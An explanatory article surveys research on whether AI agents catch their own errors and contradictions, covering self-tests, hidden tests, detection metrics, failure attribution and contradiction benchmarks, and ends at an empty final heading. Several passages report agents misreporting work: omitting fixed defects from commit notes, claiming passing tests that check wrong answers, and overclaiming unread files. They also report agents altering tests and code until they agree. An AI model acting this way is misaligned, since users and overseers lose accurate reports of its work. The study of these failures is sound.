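# Whether AI systems detect their own contradictions and errors without human oversight

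## What it means for an AI system to catch its own errors

Self-verification is any check, sound or unsound, that an AI system makes of its own work before presenting it as finished. Examples range from rereading an answer to running a thousand tests. Self-verification now matters more in practice because companies give AI systems, especially programming systems, tasks that last for hours. Anthropic's *Best practices*, a guide to its programming tool Claude Code, describes a user who may watch the work, redirect it or "step away entirely". A user who steps away relies on the system to catch its own mistakes, and has to find any that it misses later.

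### From language model to agent

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text. The software first converts the input text, called the prompt, into tokens, which are whole numbers that stand for words or pieces of words. The model then computes how likely each possible next token is, and the software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Each new token therefore depends on everything before it, including the model's own output. The context window is the maximum amount of text, input and output combined, that the model can process at once.

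A language model on its own only produces text. An agent is a language model that acts in steps through tools, such as a command that edits a file or runs a program. The harness is the software around the model that offers the tools, keeps the history and executes the commands. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the user's request to the model. If the model's output contains a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again, sometimes hundreds of times. If the output is a message to the user, such as Bolin's example "I added the architecture.md you asked for", the cycle stops until the user replies. It stops even if the file doesn't exist, because no step in the cycle checks the message against the files on disk.

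The harness sends the whole history back to the model at every step. When the history grows too long for the context window, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* distinguishes the session, a complete log of everything that happened, from the context window, which holds only what the harness passes on. An agent's earlier mistake can therefore be missing from its context window but still be in the log. A run is one complete attempt at a task, together with its recorded steps. In its definitions for evaluating agents, Anthropic calls the attempt a "trial" and the record a "transcript".

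### Noticing, locating, repairing, telling

A claim that a system "verifies its own work" can refer to any of four abilities. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) separates three of them for mathematical problems: judging whether a solution is correct, identifying the step where the first error occurs, and producing a solution with the right answer. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues) divides the process into a first response, feedback on it and a refined response, so judging correctness and locating the error are both part of the feedback. Neither scheme includes the fourth ability, telling the user what went wrong, which matters a good deal if the user was not watching.

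An invented example shows how these come apart. A shop asks an agent for a function that adds up all orders from a start date to an end date, both days included. The agent writes:

```python
def total(orders, start, end):
    return sum(o.amount for o in orders if start <= o.date < end)
```

The sign before `end` should be `<=`, because the function leaves out the last day. The shop's March file holds three orders, of 100 euros on the 1st, 60 on the 15th and 40 on the 31st, so the function returns 160 instead of 200.

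The agent may never notice the error, since 160 is a plausible number and the program runs without an error message, so it reports the task as done. Or it compares 160 with the shop's accounts and notices that 40 is missing, but looks for the cause in the wrong place. The missing order is the last line of the file, so the agent rewrites the code that reads the file, and the total stays at 160. Even if the agent traces the error to the comparison with `end`, it can get the repair wrong. Suppose it changes the condition to include the day after `end` as well. March now gives 200, since the file has no order for 1 April, and the agent stops, having replaced the old error with a new one. Or it repairs the function correctly and reports "monthly totals work, all tests pass", but doesn't mention that the February total was also too low. The agent computed that total the day before with the faulty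 version, and the shop has already sent it to its accountant.

An agent can also complete a later step without an earlier one. If the shop asks it to write the function again, it may happen to produce `<=` and remove an error it never noticed. Li suggests that something like this explains why one older model corrected 29% of its wrong solutions although it recognised only 10% of them as wrong. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), a study of models' internal workings, similarly found that a model's stated confidence helped to predict which errors it would detect, but not which ones it could correct.

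An agent can fix errors without reporting them, and it can usefully report an error it hasn't been able to locate or fix. In *TinyMonOS*, Monperrus (2026) followed a Claude agent that wrote a small operating system and the tools that build it. The agent fixed 113 defects in the system, but only 59 appear in its commit messages, the notes that accompany each saved version of the code. Fixing a bug between saves isn't improper, but someone who read only the notes would think the work had gone much more smoothly than the log shows. By contrast, if an agent working for a shop reports that "the total is 40 short of the accounts and I could not find out why", it hasn't found or fixed the error, but the shop knows not to use the number.

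### Contradictions and errors

A contradiction consists of two statements, or a statement and an action, by the same system that cannot both be right. For example, if an agent writes the comment "includes the start and end dates" above code that leaves out the end date, the comment and the code contradict each other. Anyone can find this contradiction by comparing the two, without knowing what the user requested. The comparison shows that at least one of them is wrong, but determining which requires checking the request.

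An error is a departure from a standard outside the work, such as the request, the shop's accounts or the behaviour of a real machine. Suppose a request for sales "to 31 March" is meant to include the 31st, but an agent writes a function that leaves that day out, with the comment "up to, but not including, the end date". The function is wrong, but comparing it with the comment won't reveal the error because the two agree. Every contradiction involves an error, but many errors produce no contradiction, so a system that removes all its contradictions may only have made its mistakes consistent. The agent can also check its work against part of the outside standard, because the request is in its prompt. But it has to interpret the request to do so, and if it misread "to 31 March" the first time, it may well misread it the same way again.

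A common way to look for a model's errors without an answer key is to ask the same question many times and distrust answers that vary. The answers can differ because software usually picks each token with some randomness. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, define the case in which this method fails. They take the answer the model gives when the software always picks the likeliest token, and draw 15 more with randomness switched on. They then test whether the answers imply one another. If all 16 mean the same thing and are false, the error is "self-consistent". A detector that measures disagreement finds none, just as it would for a correct answer that the model gives every time.

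Programs can be consistently wrong too. In TinyMonOS, one of the agent's tools dropped a number from a multiplication, so programs miscalculated where each item of an array, a numbered list in memory, was stored. They wrote items to the wrong place and read them back from the same place, so the mistakes cancelled out. The defect surfaced only when a program had to read an array filled in by the Linux kernel, which the agent had not written. Monperrus concludes that when one program does both the writing and the reading, a passed test shows only that the program agrees with itself.

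### Rereading, running, and asking a fresh copy

The simplest check is to have the model reread what it wrote, with no new information. Kamoi and colleagues call correction on this basis intrinsic. The method is appealing because recognising an error is hypothesised to be easier than avoiding it, but it is unclear how a reasoner could respond to an error that it has, by assumption, failed to detect. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) takes up this old puzzle from the philosophy of knowledge and argues that it has less force for AI systems than for people. The information a system contains may differ from the information that shapes which conclusions it keeps, and from the information it can use to assess itself. Signs of an error can therefore exist inside the system without affecting its assessment of its own work. Kumaran and colleagues found internal signals that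 predicted error detection beyond what the models' stated confidence predicted. Rereading could therefore work in principle, but a model may have a useful internal signal and still fail to review its work well.

Tools give an agent information that the model did not generate, such as the number 160 that its function returns for the March file. But a result exposes an error only if there is something to compare it with. One defect in TinyMonOS made the system treat every typed letter b as a backspace, so typing "build" produced "uild". The system didn't crash or show an error message, but a test caught the defect by comparing the screen with the expected text. An agent that ran the program and checked only for error messages would have missed the defect and gone on to the next task.

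A system can also hand its work to a fresh copy of the model. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) defines this as review in a new session that contains only the finished work and a standard review prompt, without the conversation that led to it. Anthropic's *Give Claude a feedback loop*, a training page for developers, similarly distinguishes the tests a session runs on its own work as it goes from a final check in a fresh context window, where the verdict is "not colored by the assumptions that produced the code". A fresh copy can also run the code, so the checks are easy to combine.

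A fresh copy of the model still has the same training. Lecture slides from the University of Texas, *Cross model verification*, list two weaknesses of an agent that certifies its own fix. The first is that its initial diagnosis anchors the second look, which a new session remedies. The second is that it has blind spots common to its whole model family. These persist in a new session, so the slides recommend using a different model. However, Song (2026) points out in *When Does a Second Model Help?* that even a model from another developer may have learned from the same data and make the same mistakes.

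A reviewer who sees only the finished work, however, cannot compare it with the request. If it sees only the shop's function and the comment "up to, but not including, the end date", it has nothing to object to. The harness can pass along the request with the code, which gives the fresh copy a chance to read the request differently.

### Self-tests and hidden tests

A software test runs code on an input and compares the actual result with an expected one. For the shop, a good test would feed the three March orders to the function and check that it returns 200. A self-test is a test that the agent writes or chooses and runs on its own code. It supplies an expected value, which simply running the program does not, so agents rely heavily on self-tests when deciding that they are done.

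An agent that has misread the request may write a test that expects 160 instead of 200. If its code also returns 160, the test passes, and the agent truthfully reports that all tests pass even though the code is wrong. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) call this error propagation in *On the risk of coding before testing* and attribute it to two causes. The model brings the same assumptions to the code and the tests, and because it continues from whatever is already in its context, faulty code it has just written influences the tests that follow. In their experiments, tests that models wrote before any code detected 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written after faulty code. Writing the tests first helped, but most faults went undetected in both cases.

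Agents can also take a test's expected results from the code being tested, which turns any bug in that code into a requirement of the test. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) lists this among the habits of agents that write tests for existing projects. Repeated rounds of testing and revision do not necessarily help. When a self-test fails, the agent has to decide whether the code or the test is wrong. *TDD-Agent* (2026), a study of agents that develop code and tests together, notes that an agent may change correct code to pass a wrong test or discard a correct test to keep wrong code. After enough rounds, the code and tests can agree with each other and still miss part of what the task requires.

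Tests are just as often weak because they leave something out. The TinyMonOS assembler, which turns written instructions into machine code, mishandled one directive that none of the agent's tests for the assembler used. The program that starts the machine used that directive, so the machine would not start.

Evaluators get around an agent's blind spots by judging its work with hidden tests, which the agent cannot see. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, took theirs from the histories of open-source projects. A set of tests qualified if the new tests failed on the code before the human developers' change and passed after it. The agent receives a written specification, works until it considers the request satisfied, and submits. A separate program then runs the hidden tests without showing the agent the result, and the agent gets its next request in a new conversation,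 building on the same code. A silent miss is work that the agent submits as finished but that fails the hidden tests. In *FeatureArc* (2026), another trial of coding agents, passing the agent's own tests barely predicted the result of the hidden ones.

People chose hidden tests as a standard, and these tests have gaps too. Cuadron and Gupta state that their hidden tests don't measure the user's intent or the code's readability. If the shop's hidden tests include no order on the last day of a month, the faulty function passes them too.

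Any figure for how well a system catches its errors therefore depends on who supplied the expected answers. The shop's agent has made no mistake if the correct answer is 160, as its own test assumes, but it has missed an error if the correct answer is 200. The figure also depends on conditions such as whether the agent could run code, whether the request was still in its context, and whether anybody had asked it to look for a problem. It should be reported with a count of false alarms, since a checker that rejects everything catches every error.

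## How self-checking is measured

A checker can fail by accepting wrong work or by rejecting correct work. Both kinds of failure are counted the same way whether the checker is the agent that did the work, a fresh copy of it or a different model.

### Sensitivity, specificity and Youden's J

Sensitivity is the share of wrong work that a checker rejects, and specificity is the share of correct work that it accepts. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 code changes are wrong, and that a checker gives these verdicts:

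| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong changes | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Right changes | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The checker flags 20 of the 100 wrong changes, a sensitivity of 0.20, and accepts 855 of the 900 right ones, a specificity of 0.95. Its accuracy, the share of all its verdicts that are right, is (20 + 855)/1,000, or 87.5%. A rule that accepts every change would have a higher accuracy, 90%, without catching any errors. In this example, accuracy mostly measures how a checker treats right changes, because they outnumber wrong ones nine to one.

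Youden's J, a statistic from diagnostic testing, corrects for this:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

The checker's J is 0.20 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.15. A perfect checker has a J of 1. Accepting everything gives 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, rejecting everything gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and rejecting at random also gives 0 on average. A user who keeps only the changes this checker accepts keeps 935, of which 80 are wrong. The error rate falls only from 10% to about 8.6%, and someone has to recheck 45 correct changes.

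J also stays the same when errors become rarer. If only 10 of the 1,000 changes were wrong, the same checker would catch 2 of them and raise about 50 false alarms. Its accuracy would rise to about 94%, although the checker had not improved. Its precision, the share of its rejections that are justified, would fall from 31% to about 4%. For this reason, *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends J or balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which always ranks checkers in the same order as J. In one example, two checkers look for safety violations in 1,000 responses, 83 of which contain one. Checker A finds 63 violations and raises 133 false alarms. Checker B finds 47 and raises 69. B has the higher accuracy (90% against 85%), but accepting every response would give a higher accuracy still (92%). A has the higher J (0.61 against 0.49).

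Their argument is mainly about using a checker to compare models. If a share x of an agent's work is wrong, the checker rejects

sensitivity × x + (1 − specificity) × (1 − x)

of it. Subtracting this expression for one agent from the same expression for another leaves J times the true difference between them. With a J of 0.15, an agent with 10% wrong work and an agent with 20% look only 1.5 percentage points apart.

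A company that wants to filter an agent's work cannot choose between A and B on J alone. A finds 16 more violations than B but raises 64 more false alarms, so the better choice depends on how harmful a missed violation is compared with a false alarm. Sensitivity and specificity should therefore be reported alongside J.

### Where the errors come from

To measure sensitivity, an evaluator needs work that is known to be wrong, and an easy way to get it is to plant an error. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) puts the same wrong statement either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, then lets the model continue. If the model corrects the error only when it appears to be the user's, lack of knowledge can't explain its failure to correct the error in its own reply. Only planted errors allow such a clean comparison. However, the model didn't make these errors itself,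 and some of them, such as a sum that is off by one, are simpler than those a capable model makes in practice. The evaluator must also be able to write the beginning of the model's reply, which most commercial models don't allow.

Missing a planted error is informative only if the error could have been found. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) hid defects in collections of files that agents had to review. Before the experiment, they confirmed that a model given only the relevant files reported each defect and stopped reporting it once they removed it.

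Errors that a model makes naturally are more realistic but harder to interpret. When a model doesn't correct such an error, it may lack the knowledge to do so, or it may have the knowledge and not use it. An evaluator who collects errors from finished answers also gets only those the model failed to catch while writing, so the model's score for catching them at that stage is zero by construction. Models are also harder to compare, because each is tested on different errors. A strong model may leave only subtle errors and so catch a smaller share of them than a weak model catches of its more obvious ones.

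Pairing a wrong and a right version of the same work removes some of these difficulties. Cuadron and Gupta paired wrong implementations with correct ones that the same agent had written for the same request in another attempt. They asked models to accept or reject each implementation without knowing who wrote it. A model that rejects work because the request is difficult or the style is unfamiliar will reject both versions, which doesn't raise its score. None of the ten models they tested had a J above 0.15, the value in the example above. Because half the items in such a test are wrong, it doesn't measure how many false alarms a user would face where errors are rare.

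### Following an agent through a long run

Hidden tests after each request show when an error enters the code and whether later work removes it, but they check only what the agent submits. If one agent makes ten mistakes and catches seven before submitting, while another makes three and catches none, both submit three mistakes and can get the same test results. A count of silent misses therefore measures the errors that reach the user, and someone has to read the log to learn how many the agent noticed while working.

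Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, had people mark the first wrong step in each agent run. They define a wrong step as one where the agent commits to something rather than merely looking around, the decision is wrong on the evidence available at that moment, and it leads away from any path that could still solve the task. A reasonable guess that turns out badly is therefore not an error. Two people marked each run separately, and a third settled disagreements. Agreement between the first two, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step was the first wrong one. A kappa of 0 means they agreed no more often than chance, and 1 means they always agreed.

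One way to measure self-detection is to count the steps between an agent's error and its recognition of that error. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a study of agents that operate computer applications, ten graduate students marked the step that caused a failure and the step at which the agent first explicitly recognised it. If an agent overwrites the wrong spreadsheet at step 12 and first remarks on it at step 40, the delay is 28 steps. The average delay leaves out the worst cases, in which the agent never recognises the failure, so the share of such cases should be reported with it.

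Reading long runs takes a lot of work, so some teams use models to help label them. *Failure as a Process* (2026) covers 1,794 runs of coding agents and more than 63,000 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people then reviewed each failed run independently. Their agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.78 to 0.94. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) showed its annotators suggestions from three models before they marked the decisive error. People made the final decision in both projects, but two people who correct the same draft are likely to agree more than two who start from scratch, so a higher kappa doesn't necessarily mean better labels.

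A failed run may also have no single step where it went wrong. Rahman and colleagues report that in about 43% of failed runs, the failure built up gradually, without a turning point.

Smyth and colleagues compare an agent's report with its log to count overclaims, which are reports of work that the log shows the agent did not do. This does not require finding where the work went wrong. In their file reviews, a program lists the lines that occur in only one file. If none of a file's unique lines appeared in the output of a tool, the agent cannot have read that file. One such line is enough for a file to count as read, so the measure errs in the agent's favor. It can establish that a report is false without anyone assessing the quality of the review, but an agent that opened every file and misunderstood all of them would pass.

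### How scores go wrong

Experimenters often make the mistake of telling the model when its answer is wrong and calling the result self-correction. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. When it reconsiders all 100 answers, it corrects 8 wrong ones but changes 10 right ones to wrong, so its score drops to 68. If the experimenter instead checks the answers and asks the model to reconsider only the 30 wrong ones, it corrects the same 8, has no chance to change a right answer, and scores 78. The improvement comes from the experimenter's knowledge of the answers, which a user of the model would not have.

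Kamoi and colleagues found that well-known work from 2023 used correct answers to guide self-correction. RCI prompting, a method in which a model criticises and improves its own answers, left an answer alone if it matched the correct one. Reflexion, which has an agent learn from written reflections on its failures, generated its feedback by comparing answers with the correct ones. Kamoi and colleagues also describe a less obvious problem, that starting from needlessly bad answers inflates the gain. In some tasks of a method called Self-Refine, the prompt for the first answer contained examples with wrong labels, while the prompt for the correction had proper instructions, so part of the apparent self-correction came from fixing a bad prompt. Their checklist for experiments rules out using correct answers during self-correction and recommends measuring error detection directly instead of inferring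 it from the final score.

Telling an agent that its work has failed is a valid way to measure how well it repairs errors after an outside check, but it doesn't show whether the agent would have noticed the errors on its own.

Leading questions also distort scores. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, Yang (2026) gave six models 123 short passages from essays, each with three to seven language errors, and varied what the prompt said about the number of errors. When the stated number rose by four, the GPT and Claude models reported between 3.3 and 3.7 more errors in the same text, while the two Gemini models' counts barely changed. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found one when asked neutrally. When told there were six, it repeated that correction and added five unsupported ones. On a subset of 83 passages, stating the true number raised the models'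 score for the count by 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, but raised their score for the corrections by only 0.04.

Telling the models only that a text contains errors had a much smaller effect. Two of the six models found significantly more errors, about 0.6 more per passage. Asking a model to find the mistake is still a poor test if every item contains one, because specificity can't be computed without correct items. A model that always claims to see a mistake would appear to detect them all.

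A prompt can also make models report fewer errors. *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (2026) tested two models on detecting code smells, patterns that suggest poor design. When the prompt included a claim that the code had already passed an automatic analysis, the models almost stopped reporting defects, and for some kinds of smell they found none. Reviewing models may well encounter similar claims in practice, such as when a harness gives a fresh copy of the model the code together with the agent's message "all tests pass".

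Another mistake in reading the log of a long run is to count a reaction to an error message as self-detection. If a program crashes and the agent writes "I used the wrong path", the crash revealed the mistake. Rahman and colleagues count the two separately. Agents acknowledged their first mistake at some point in 61.5% of the runs that had one, but they caught it when nothing was visibly broken in only about one run in seven. Reacting to error messages is useful, but some mistakes, such as the shop's total of 160 euros, don't produce one.

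### Model judges

Many of these measurements rely on a model judge, a language model that grades or labels another model's output. How far to trust a judge depends on the information it is given. Tsui used a judge to compare final answers with known correct ones, and three judges from different developers agreed on 95% of 238 samples. Rahman and colleagues had two judges sort mistakes into 88 categories. Agreement corrected for chance (kappa) was only 0.30 for the exact category and 0.66 for the ten broader families, so the researchers draw no conclusions from single categories. Both judges were Gemini models, so even the 0.66 may partly reflect shared tendencies.

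A judge without a correct answer to compare with can have high accuracy even if it can't tell failures from successes. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, asked a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters how likely it was that each of 660 customer-service runs had failed. It gave the maximum score to 640 of them, including all 64 that had succeeded. If the maximum score counts as a prediction of failure, the model was right 87% of the time, because 596 of the runs had failed. Its specificity was zero and its J was slightly negative. The transcripts didn't contain enough information to judge success, which depended on the final state of a database, and a successful run could end with the same polite hand-off as a failed one. The test used one model and one prompt, and a judge with access to the database might do much better.

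### A rule that always names the last step

Naagarajan and Streif also examined a harder task, finding the decisive step in a failed run. They used τ-bench, a public test in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop. They compared several methods against a rule that always picks the last step, regardless of what happened in the run. The table gives the results for Llama agents of two sizes, alongside those of a method that uses the agent's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while producing its output.

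| Agent and task | Failed runs | Always the last step | Method using internal activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, airline | 39 | 67% | 31% |
| Llama 8B, airline | 34 | 88% | 53% |
| Llama 8B, shop | 110 | 96% | 12% |

GPT-4o, which read the runs as a judge, also did worse than the rule on every one of these sets.

This follows from how the runs were labelled. The researchers replay each failed run and check after every step whether the correct remaining actions could still bring the database to the right state. The decisive step is the one that makes this impossible, such as cancelling the wrong booking. But most of these agents gave up and passed the customer to a human while the task was still possible, so their runs had no such step. For these runs, the researchers by convention label the point where the agent gave up, which is at or near the end. Some runs also had few steps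 to choose from, and 14 of the smaller agent's 34 failed airline runs had only one.

In a larger set of 596 failures, replay could confirm a decisive step in only 66, or 11.1%. The share was 36.4% for the airline and 2.3% for the shop, where the rule had looked best. On 38 failures with a confirmed step, the best rule based only on position was right 44.2% of the time, against 42.5% for random guessing, which does well because many of the runs are short. With only 38 runs, the uncertainty ranges from about 29% to 61%, so the rule may still have a modest advantage, but the range excludes scores near 96%.

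The judges did poorly partly because they misunderstood what the label marked. GPT-4o tended to look for an early cause, while the label marked the later point where the agent gave up. Explaining this convention to the Mistral judge raised its accuracy from 41% to 85% on the smaller agent's airline runs and from 5% to 31% on the larger agent's, but the judge still did not beat the rule.

Naagarajan and Streif propose reporting positional lift, which is a method's accuracy minus that of the best rule that always names the first, middle or last step as the wrong one. They choose the rule on one half of the runs and score it on the other. Across five benchmarks, six of the 30 combinations of method and test set reliably beat the matching rule. In all six, a model was looking for the first wrong step in a mathematical solution. None of the methods they ran on agent logs reliably beat the rule.

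Published systems did better on Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs by groups of agents, where six of ten published results beat the positional rule. A system called RAFFLES named the right step in 52% of the automatically generated runs, compared with 16% for always naming the first step. The choice of rule matters, since always naming the second step scores 26% on these runs, slightly above the best result in the benchmark's original publication. On the hand-made runs, the original publication's best result was 8.6%, below the 12.1% for always naming the last step. Locating errors in agent logs is possible, but a percentage without a positional baseline is weak evidence that a method can do it.

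In coding, too, the share of failed runs with a decisive step depends on when a run counts as lost. In 198 failed runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of repair tasks from real software projects, the researchers applied the human developers' repair after each step of the agent's work. They found a decisive step in 7.6% of the runs when a run counted as lost once that repair no longer made the tests pass, and in 52.4% when it counted as lost once the repair could no longer be applied to the changed files.

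Judging only whether a run failed also requires a baseline, because failed runs tend to be longer. The usual score is the probability that a method rates a failed run as more suspicious than a successful one, where 0.5 is chance. Counting steps alone scored 0.72 on the 660 customer-service runs. Measuring how far the agent's internal activations differed from those in successful runs scored 0.79, but only 0.62 on failures where no tool had reported an error.

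A monitor that combined several such signals caught 63% of failures and flagged 10% of successful runs, for a J of 0.53. In this data, where 87% of the runs had failed, 98% of its alarms were correct. At the same rates, 25% of alarms would be correct if 5% of runs failed, and 6% would be correct if 1% failed. Naagarajan and Streif therefore advise using such a monitor to decide which runs people should review first, not to replace their review.

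## Experiments on noticing contradictions

In experiments, some language models that follow long chains of consistent statements without a mistake miss a plain contradiction between two statements. Contradictions should be among the easier errors for a model to notice, because both conflicting statements are in the text.

### Contradictions in the prompt

Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, gave ten models lists of positions on an invented map, for example that one object lies 5 units east and 2 units north of another. Each list had one more relation than was needed to fix every position, and the relations could not all be true. The researchers asked each model for the direction from one object to another and told it to answer "INCONSISTENT" if the information conflicted. Across 380 prompts, GPT-4o flagged the conflict 15% of the time,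 DeepSeek-R1 58% and o4-mini 99%. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which are trained to write out long working before they answer. DeepSeek-V3, which lacks that training, flagged 38%, and the small Llama 3 8B flagged 9%.

Every list in the test was contradictory, so these figures measure sensitivity (how often a model noticed a contradiction) but not specificity (how often it correctly accepted a consistent list). The maps had 20 objects, which form exactly 380 ordered pairs, so the prompts may all have come from a single map. Still, the gap between GPT-4o and o4-mini is too wide to be due to chance.

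Unlike the previous test, *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, 2026) doesn't tell models that the premises may conflict. Each prompt gives a chain of rules (if A then B, if B then C, and so on up to F), states that A is true, and adds a separate premise that C is false. The model must say whether F is "True", "False" or "Indeterminate". Since A and the rules imply that C is true, the premises conflict, and the benchmark counts only "Indeterminate" as correct. The conflict concerns a middle link, so a model can't find it by matching the words of the question.

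Islam and colleagues tested sixteen open-weight models that anyone can download and run on a single consumer graphics card. None is among the strongest models of 2026. The main panel had five instruction-tuned models, which developers train to answer requests directly: Gemma 4 12B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Phi-4-mini and Granite 3.3 8B. Each scored zero in 40 trials, usually by answering "True". Of two larger instruction-tuned models, Gemma 3 27B also scored zero and Mistral Small 24B was right once in 320 trials. Nine reasoning-tuned models scored between 7.5% and 72.5%, with gpt-oss-20b and a small version of DeepSeek-R1 tied for the highest score. All sixteen fell well short of the benchmark's 95% threshold for reliability.

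The six models that scored zero made no mistakes on consistent chains of 128 rules, so they could follow the rules. But the prompt never told them to use "Indeterminate" for conflicting premises, and "True" is a defensible answer because in classical logic contradictory premises imply every statement. The instruction-tuned models also had little room to reason, since their output was limited to at most 128 tokens, compared with 6,000 or more for the reasoning models. The zeros are therefore weak evidence that these models cannot detect a contradiction, but they do suggest that such a model, if given conflicting information without a warning, is likely to give an ordinary answer.

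Accuracy also depended on where the conflicting premise appeared. The small DeepSeek-R1 model answered correctly in 90% of trials when the premise came last and in 55% when it came first, but two of the larger reasoning models did better when it came first.

In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, a commercial model from 2026, on 891 news articles, encyclopedia entries and stories, about half of which contained a planted contradiction. For example, one novel is introduced as the fulfilment of a promise to a dying man, but later described as the result of a bet between two friends. GPT-6 Sol missed 31% of the contradictions and raised a false alarm on 13% of the documents without one, for a J of about 0.55. On 755 step-by-step solutions to reasoning problems, it missed 63% and raised false alarms on 7%, for a J of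 0.30. The labels for those solutions also cover incoherent reasoning, so some of the misses may not be strict contradictions.

GPT-6 Sol caught 93% of the contradictions created by adding a sentence to a document, but only 53% of those created by replacing one, perhaps because a replacement removes the statement it most directly contradicts. It caught 90% of conflicts over a number or a negation, but 40% of conflicts over a person's feelings or point of view. Liu and colleagues asked the model for a verdict without an explanation, and it might have done better with more room to reason. Its stated confidence was a poor guide to its mistakes. Across the five kinds of error in the study, it stated a confidence of 90% or more in 69% of its wrong verdicts.

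### Contradictions in a model's own statements

In an early study of models that contradict themselves, *Self-Contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2023) had four models write short encyclopedia entries on 30 subjects. For each sentence, they gave the model the preceding text and asked for a new sentence about the same fact. ChatGPT, for example, wrote that the computer scientist William T. Freeman was born on 15 August 1955, and the second time gave the year as 1960. He was born in 1957. The second sentence contradicted the first for 17.7% of ChatGPT's sentences and 15.7% of GPT-4's. In 63.1% of ChatGPT's contradictions, both versions were false.

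Mündler and colleagues showed ChatGPT pairs of sentences it had written about the same fact and asked whether they conflicted. It found 83% of its own contradictions, and 84% of the pairs it flagged were real contradictions. But the entry ChatGPT originally wrote contains only the first sentence of each pair, so the contradiction can't be found by reading the entry alone. Software has to prompt the model again for the second sentence and compare the two, which took about 79 times as many tokens as writing the entry.

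Lin and colleagues found a similar split in newer models. They asked which of two historical figures was born first, for every pair in a group of 20, and checked whether the answers fitted a single order. Answers that put Anna before Ben, Ben before Carl and Carl before Anna, for example, do not. On a scale from 0% (all answers fit one order) to 100% (the worst possible result), o4-mini, which had flagged 99% of the contradictory maps, scored 3.7% for recent figures and 14.7% for older ones such as the medieval writer Wace. Each comparison was a separate question, so the model never had its answers side by side.

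In a conversation, the earlier statement is normally still available for comparison. Lewis, Perrault and colleagues (2025), in *VISTA*, built a checker that uses a language model to split each turn into separate claims and compare them with a list of claims from earlier turns. They ran it on 250 dialogues in which a model's turn contradicts an earlier one and 250 in which it doesn't. They also tested the checker with the full dialogue added to the prompt and, for comparison, had the model judge the dialogue directly, without splitting it into claims. The table gives the share of contradictions found, with J in brackets.

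| Model | List of claims only | List and full dialogue | Direct judgment of the dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 15% (0.08) | 86% (0.72) | 87% (0.79) |
| GPT-4o | 62% (0.53) | 83% (0.64) | 64% (0.56) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21% (0.20) | 61% (0.54) | 52% (0.44) |
| Qwen3 32B | 53% (0.31) | 78% (0.47) | 75% (0.40) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1% (0.00) | 31% (0.16) | 94% (0.07) |

GPT-5 went from nearly the worst result to the best when it was given the conversation. Lewis and colleagues show why the conversation helps with an example in which one claim places the assistant's brother out of town and another places him in the city. Both claims could be true if there were two brothers, and only the dialogue makes clear that there is one. Llama scored 94% but raised many false alarms, accepting only about 12% of the sound dialogues.

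The first column resembles what happens in long agent sessions when a harness replaces an agent's history with a shorter version. The agent keeps something like a list of earlier claims but loses the wording around them. The VISTA results suggest that even a strong model may then miss a conflict it would have caught in the original text. They don't show how well GPT-5 monitors itself, however, because the dialogues came from an existing dataset rather than from GPT-5.

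Few published tests measure whether the strongest models of 2026 can find contradictions in their own long texts. The closest is *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), in which 21 models compared pairs of conversations. One conversation in each pair contained a single planted flaw, either a contradiction between turns or one of six other faults. A model got credit only if it named the worse conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each ranked higher on conversations they had generated themselves. GPT-5.5 ranked second on its own and seventh on Opus 4.7's, while Opus 4.7 ranked third on its own and eleventh on GPT-5.5's.

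So a model can find the flaw in a text it wrote, and having written it may even help. But these models had inserted the flaws on instruction, and the ranking combines all seven kinds of flaw. A model could find it much harder to spot a contradiction that it produced by accident in work it treats as correct.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence from short answers. It collected wrong answers from 18 recent models to questions that most people find easy. In 132 cases, the model made a mistake while carrying out a simple procedure on a text. In 42 of these, it worked out the correct result step by step, then gave a different final answer a few lines later and ended its response without resolving the contradiction. The developers' smallest models made 111 of the 132 mistakes. A model classified the errors, and the researchers only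 spot-checked its labels.

Kelly and colleagues also looked for signs of doubt. Claude models hedged or offered alternatives in 39% of the failures examined, Google's models in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. With a second model as judge, the counts were lower but the order was the same. Nobody labelled the correct answers for hedging, so it is unclear whether the Claude models hedge more when they are wrong or hedge more in general.

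### Asking the same question again

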